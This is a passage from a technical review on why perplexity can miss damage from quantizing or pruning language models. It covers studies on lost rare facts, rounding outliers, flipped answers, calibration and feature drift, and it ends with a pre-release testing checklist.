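| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise | TriviaQA loss | NQ-Open loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 8.36 | 7% | 10% | 15% |
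| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 | 10.86 | 16% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 | 8.67 | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 | 9.27 | 6% | 14% | 11% |

The percentage changes in perplexity and accuracy are not directly comparable. Llama's 7% rise in perplexity is only a 3% rise in negative log-likelihood, so the claim that perplexity "understates" the damage depends partly on the choice of scale. But a developer who sees a 6% rise in perplexity would hardly expect the model to lose one in seven of its correct TriviaQA answers. The ranking holds only within a model, since Gemma had the smallest rise in perplexity but lost more accuracy on TriviaQA than Llama did.

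A control experiment gives stronger evidence for this. Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error in a 4-bit version of Llama with random noise of the same overall strength. Perplexity was almost the same, 8.94 with noise and 8.84 with rounding. Of the 777 questions that the original model answered correctly, the noisy model got 506 wrong and the rounded one got 227 wrong.

The lost facts were mostly obscure. To estimate how widely known a fact was, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three original models could answer the question. When none could, the best 4-bit version lost 43% to 51% of the answers its original had gotten right. When all three could, it lost 6% to 9%, except for the smallest model, which lost 19%. The pattern remained after they accounted for the original model's confidence in its answer.

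Evidence is mixed on whether rare knowledge is lost first. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Wu and others that tested eleven compression methods on models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by a larger share on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones. The two results may both be right, because Wu and others tested larger models and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. Either way, a test set should contain both common and rare facts.

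### When small values become zero

Sathyanarayanan and Xu argue that perplexity ranks quantizers reliably as long as the rounding error behaves like random noise. Without rotation, the error often doesn't behave this way. In one type of layer, 4-bit rounding turned 93% to 98% of the input values into zeros. These values were small but together made up 19% to 31% of the input's energy (the sum of the squared values). After a full rotation, rounding values to zero removed only 0.5% of the energy.

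Perplexity can misrank quantized models when one is rotated and the other is not. An unrotated 6-bit version of Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 11.42 and scored 0.295 on questions about a long document. A rotated 4-bit version had a worse perplexity, 13.33, but scored 0.510. The test had only 50 questions, though the difference is too large for sampling error to explain. An unrotated version of Qwen3-1.7B had only 6% higher perplexity than a rotated one but lost about twice as much accuracy on TriviaQA, 23.0 percentage points against 11.7. For the other three models, closed-book accuracy losses without rotation were roughly in line with perplexity.

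As a warning sign, Sathyanarayanan and Xu propose the crest factor of the values about to be rounded:

crest factor = largest absolute value / root mean square

The crest factor is about 4 for values that follow a bell curve in layers of the usual width. Average crest factors were between 7 and 47 for unrotated inputs and between 3.5 and 3.9 for fully rotated ones.

The crest factor showed that a seemingly complete rotation had left outliers in Qwen3-4B. QuaRot, a widely used tool, cannot rotate all 9,728 values in one type of layer at once. The obvious workaround is to rotate 19 blocks of 512 values separately, but an outlier then spreads only within its own block, and the crest factor was still 7.0. Rotating all the values together lowered it to 3.9 and reduced the drop in TriviaQA score from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Of 42 popular open models, 10 have a layer that QuaRot cannot rotate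 all at once, but in most of the others that the study measured, rotating in blocks left few outliers.

A developer using perplexity would have made the same choice, since the full rotation also lowered perplexity from 10.29 to 8.67. The crest factor adds a reason to look for a better rotation, but it cannot replace a test of the model's abilities. Llama-3.2-3B had a crest factor of 27 in its worst unrotated layers, yet it did no worse on long-document tasks than a rotated version with similar perplexity.

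### Numerical answers and rare words

Ye and colleagues' study of financial tasks covers a wider range of methods. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on classification, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and on questions that mostly required calculations from financial reports. Five of the methods used a sample of WikiText to decide how to round or prune. The scores below are averages out of 100.

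| Version | Perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Plain rounding, 4-bit weights | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda, four of every eight weights removed | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

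For classification, perplexity ranks all six compressed models correctly. For numerical questions, it ranks 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, and both errors involve GPTQ. A developer choosing between the two more careful 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, would pick GPTQ for its lower perplexity and lose almost four points. On FinQA, which requires several steps of calculation, GPTQ scored 36.9 and AWQ 45.8.

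GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights so that each layer's output on the sample text stays close to the original. The sample and the test text both came from WikiText, so the quantized model's perplexity may overstate its general quality. Ye and colleagues offer a related explanation, that fitting a model to ordinary prose preserves its language understanding better than its ability to calculate, but their experiment cannot confirm it.

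Pruning did far more damage, and perplexity showed that something was wrong but not what. The model pruned with Wanda kept about 70% of its classification score but only 35% of its score on numerical questions. Many answers from the pruned models also degenerated into repetition. The worst version hit the 2,048-token limit on about 45% of the questions, compared with under 4% for the uncompressed models.

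Singh and colleagues studied the compressed files that people download to run models on their own computers. They asked each model to define 429 rare English words and, separately, to use each word in sentences. The table shows the most heavily compressed versions, which use about 2.6 bits per weight, and its last column gives the relative drop in correct definitions.

| Model | Rise in perplexity | Definitions lost |
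|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6% | 43.6% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 137.9% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 145.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 241,000% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.0-H-1B had nearly the same rise in perplexity, but Granite lost twelve times as large a share of its definitions. The rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions was still 0.96 across all nine compressed files for which Singh and colleagues measured perplexity. As with closed-book questions, the rise in perplexity could be used to rank the files roughly by loss, but not to estimate the size of the loss.

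The damage would be easy to miss in conversation, because the models could often still use words that they could no longer define. The original Granite model defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The compressed one replied that the word was not a recognized English word, but still wrote about taking a dirge through Europe. In a control test with common words, all eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost a larger share of the rare words than of the common ones. The difference was statistically significant in six of them.

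The milder compression in standard 4-bit files caused no significant loss of definitions in any model with at least a billion parameters. But losses could differ between files of the same model from different providers. At the lowest precision, one version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 61.1% of its definitions and another lost 43.6%. A developer therefore has to test the file that users will download, because results from another file of the same model at the same precision may not apply to it.

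The last row of the table shows that perplexity can reveal a broken file. The perplexity of the Qwen2.5-3B file rose from 9.04 to 21,797, and its output consisted of digits and fragments of mixed scripts. Singh and colleagues computed these perplexities from only about 51,000 tokens, without labels, so catching a broken file this way takes very little compute.

### Changes inside the network

Some researchers look for damage inside the model instead of in its answers. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of "features". Many features respond to a recognizable topic or pattern, and researchers use them to monitor or steer models. Duan ran the same text through the original Gemma-2-2B and a version with 7-bit weights, then compared each feature's activity in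 the two. Perplexity improved by 5.6%, but 18.7% of the active features had degraded, defined as a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 between their old and new activity.

The improvement in perplexity is doubtful evidence. In Duan's main test, the original model had a perplexity of 459, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model on text from the same source. Duan's test used blocks of only 256 tokens, but perplexity was still 46 with windows of 2,048 tokens. Whatever the cause, the model predicted the text badly before any compression, so a small change in perplexity is weak evidence of compression's effect. For the 6-bit version, perplexity rose by 4.0% with one way of dividing the text and fell by 3.5% with the other.

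The finding about features doesn't depend on those perplexities. It matters to anyone who builds a monitor on a model's features and then deploys a compressed version of that model, though Duan did not test whether any monitor stopped working.

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) examined a known circuit in GPT-2, a group of 26 attention heads that together work out which of two people is on the receiving end of an action. For example, if a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone, the circuit supplies the name Mary. Before pruning, the model chose the right name 94.8% of the time.

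Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the network's neurons, chosen by the size of their weights. All 26 attention heads remained in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7%, and the heads that normally copy the right name now mostly copied the wrong one. Removing 30% of the attention heads at random left accuracy higher, at 36.4%. But the model with neurons removed had the better (lower) perplexity on simple children's stories, 74.6 compared with 140.1 for the model with heads removed.

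This ranking error would not have misled anyone about whether to release the model. The original had a perplexity of 11.54, so any sensible check would have rejected both pruned versions. The experiment also used one small model and one random seed, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the method removed the neurons with the smallest or the largest weights. The experiment still shows that a pruned model can be systematically wrong on a task even though the parts that perform the task are still there.

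### Answers that change while the score stays level

Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide changes in the same way. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 50 of those wrong and 50 of the other 300 right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but 10% of its answers have changed between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues counted such "flips" in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024). Singh and colleagues report that larger models flipped fewer answers, but that even Llama-2 70B flipped 3% to 8% of them at 4 bits. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's closed-book tests of 2,000 questions, the best 4-bit version of each model lost between 139 and 164 correct answers and gained between 44 and 58. About 10% of the answers flipped, while accuracy fell by only about five percentage points.

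Many flips are harmless, because they may only replace one guess with another. They matter more when someone has approved particular answers. Singh and colleagues cite Hua and others' 2026 study of social bias in 50 quantized models, in which up to 21% of the responses changed between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. The changes were most common where the original model had been least certain.

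Flips are a particular concern for safety, because the loss of one harmful answer does not make up for the appearance of another. Faumi and Sumanathilaka cite work suggesting that pruning may disproportionately damage the circuits behind safe behaviour. None of the compression experiments described above tested whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles cannot show this, because the articles contain neither such requests nor refusals.

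Automatic scores can also miss damage that people notice. Singh and colleagues report a result by Marchisio and colleagues (2024) for a compressed multilingual model. Its performance in Japanese dropped by 1.7% on automatic benchmarks, but by 16.0% when people judged its responses to realistic prompts.

### More accurate but too confident

Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, and compression can change either. Veličković and colleagues show how the two interact using a model that answers yes-or-no questions. The model is right a share a of the time and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its average negative log-likelihood, or log-perplexity, is then

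log-perplexity = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident, while model B is right 85% of the time and always 99% confident.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| B | 85% | 99% | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| B with its confidence corrected | 85% | 85% | 0.42 | 1.53 |

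B gives more right answers than A but has worse perplexity, because each mistake adds 4.6 nats to its loss, compared with 1.6 for A. B is 99% confident, so it would have to be right 89.3% of the time to match A's perplexity. Too little confidence can also worsen perplexity. A model that is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.55, which is worse than A's.

Perplexity behaves here as a proper scoring rule should, though Veličković and colleagues treat this as a flaw in using it to choose models. B's probabilities imply one error in 100 answers, but it makes 15, which is dangerous if a doctor or another program relies on those probabilities. If only the chosen answer matters, accuracy is the better measure. The last row of the table shows a way to separate confidence from accuracy. Changing the temperature adjusts a model's confidence without changing which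 answer it ranks first. A developer can fit a temperature for each model on separate validation data and then compare their perplexities. If most of the gap disappears, compression has changed the model's confidence more than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The problem is worse on unfamiliar data. Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, log-perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with a score closely related to accuracy, so copies with lower perplexity reliably gave better answers. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities because it was very confident even when it was wrong.

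Perplexity on WikiText may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will perform in an application whose data look quite different. Loss and benchmark scores are closely linked among base models, but that link also weakened when the text used to measure loss did not match the skill being tested.

### A procedure before release

The studies support checking perplexity first but never relying on it alone. The limits suggested here are a matter of judgement, and a developer should set them before seeing the results.

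1. Compute perplexity for the exact file that users will get, on WikiText and on text from the intended application. Use the same tokens and context length as for the original model. Every model described above whose perplexity at least doubled had lost a large part of some ability, so a doubling should stop the release. A small rise only means that the model may go on to the next test.
2. If the quantizer rounds activations, measure the crest factor of each layer's input after rotation. A value well above 4 is a reason to try a fuller rotation.
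3. Ask at least 1,000 closed-book questions, including obscure ones, and count the answers lost and gained separately.
4. Test each task that the application requires, and do not average the results. Ye and colleagues recommend reporting numerical questions separately from classification. Let the model write answers of full length, and count how many hit the token limit.
5. If users will supply long documents or write in several languages, test those as well, with human judges for at least a sample.
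6. Run the original model's safety tests again, and read every answer that changed. A new harmful answer to a request that the original reliably refused should stop the release, even if the average score has improved.

The developer should release the compressed model only if its loss on the third and fourth tests is clearly below the limit. Suppose the limit is 3 percentage points and, out of 1,000 questions, the compressed model misses 40 that the original got right and gets 20 right that the original missed. The measured loss is 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. The developer cannot yet rule out a loss above the limit and needs to test more questions. Comparing the two models on the same questions keeps this interval narrow, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add almost nothing to the uncertainty.

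If a model fails, the simplest remedy is to use more bits or prune less. Changing the sample text that guides the compression can also help when the damage is large. Ye and colleagues replaced WikiText with the same amount of text from financial tasks. On numerical questions, this recovered 8.6 of the 18.3 points lost to pruning with SparseGPT, but only 8.1 of the 40.8 lost to pruning with Wanda. It made little difference for the quantized models, which had lost little.

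The tests have to be repeated for each new model, even one that performs well before compression. On numerical questions, the original Qwen3-8B scored 74.7, close to the 77.3 of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Pruning with SparseGPT lowered Qwen's score by 21.5 points and Llama's by 5.3.
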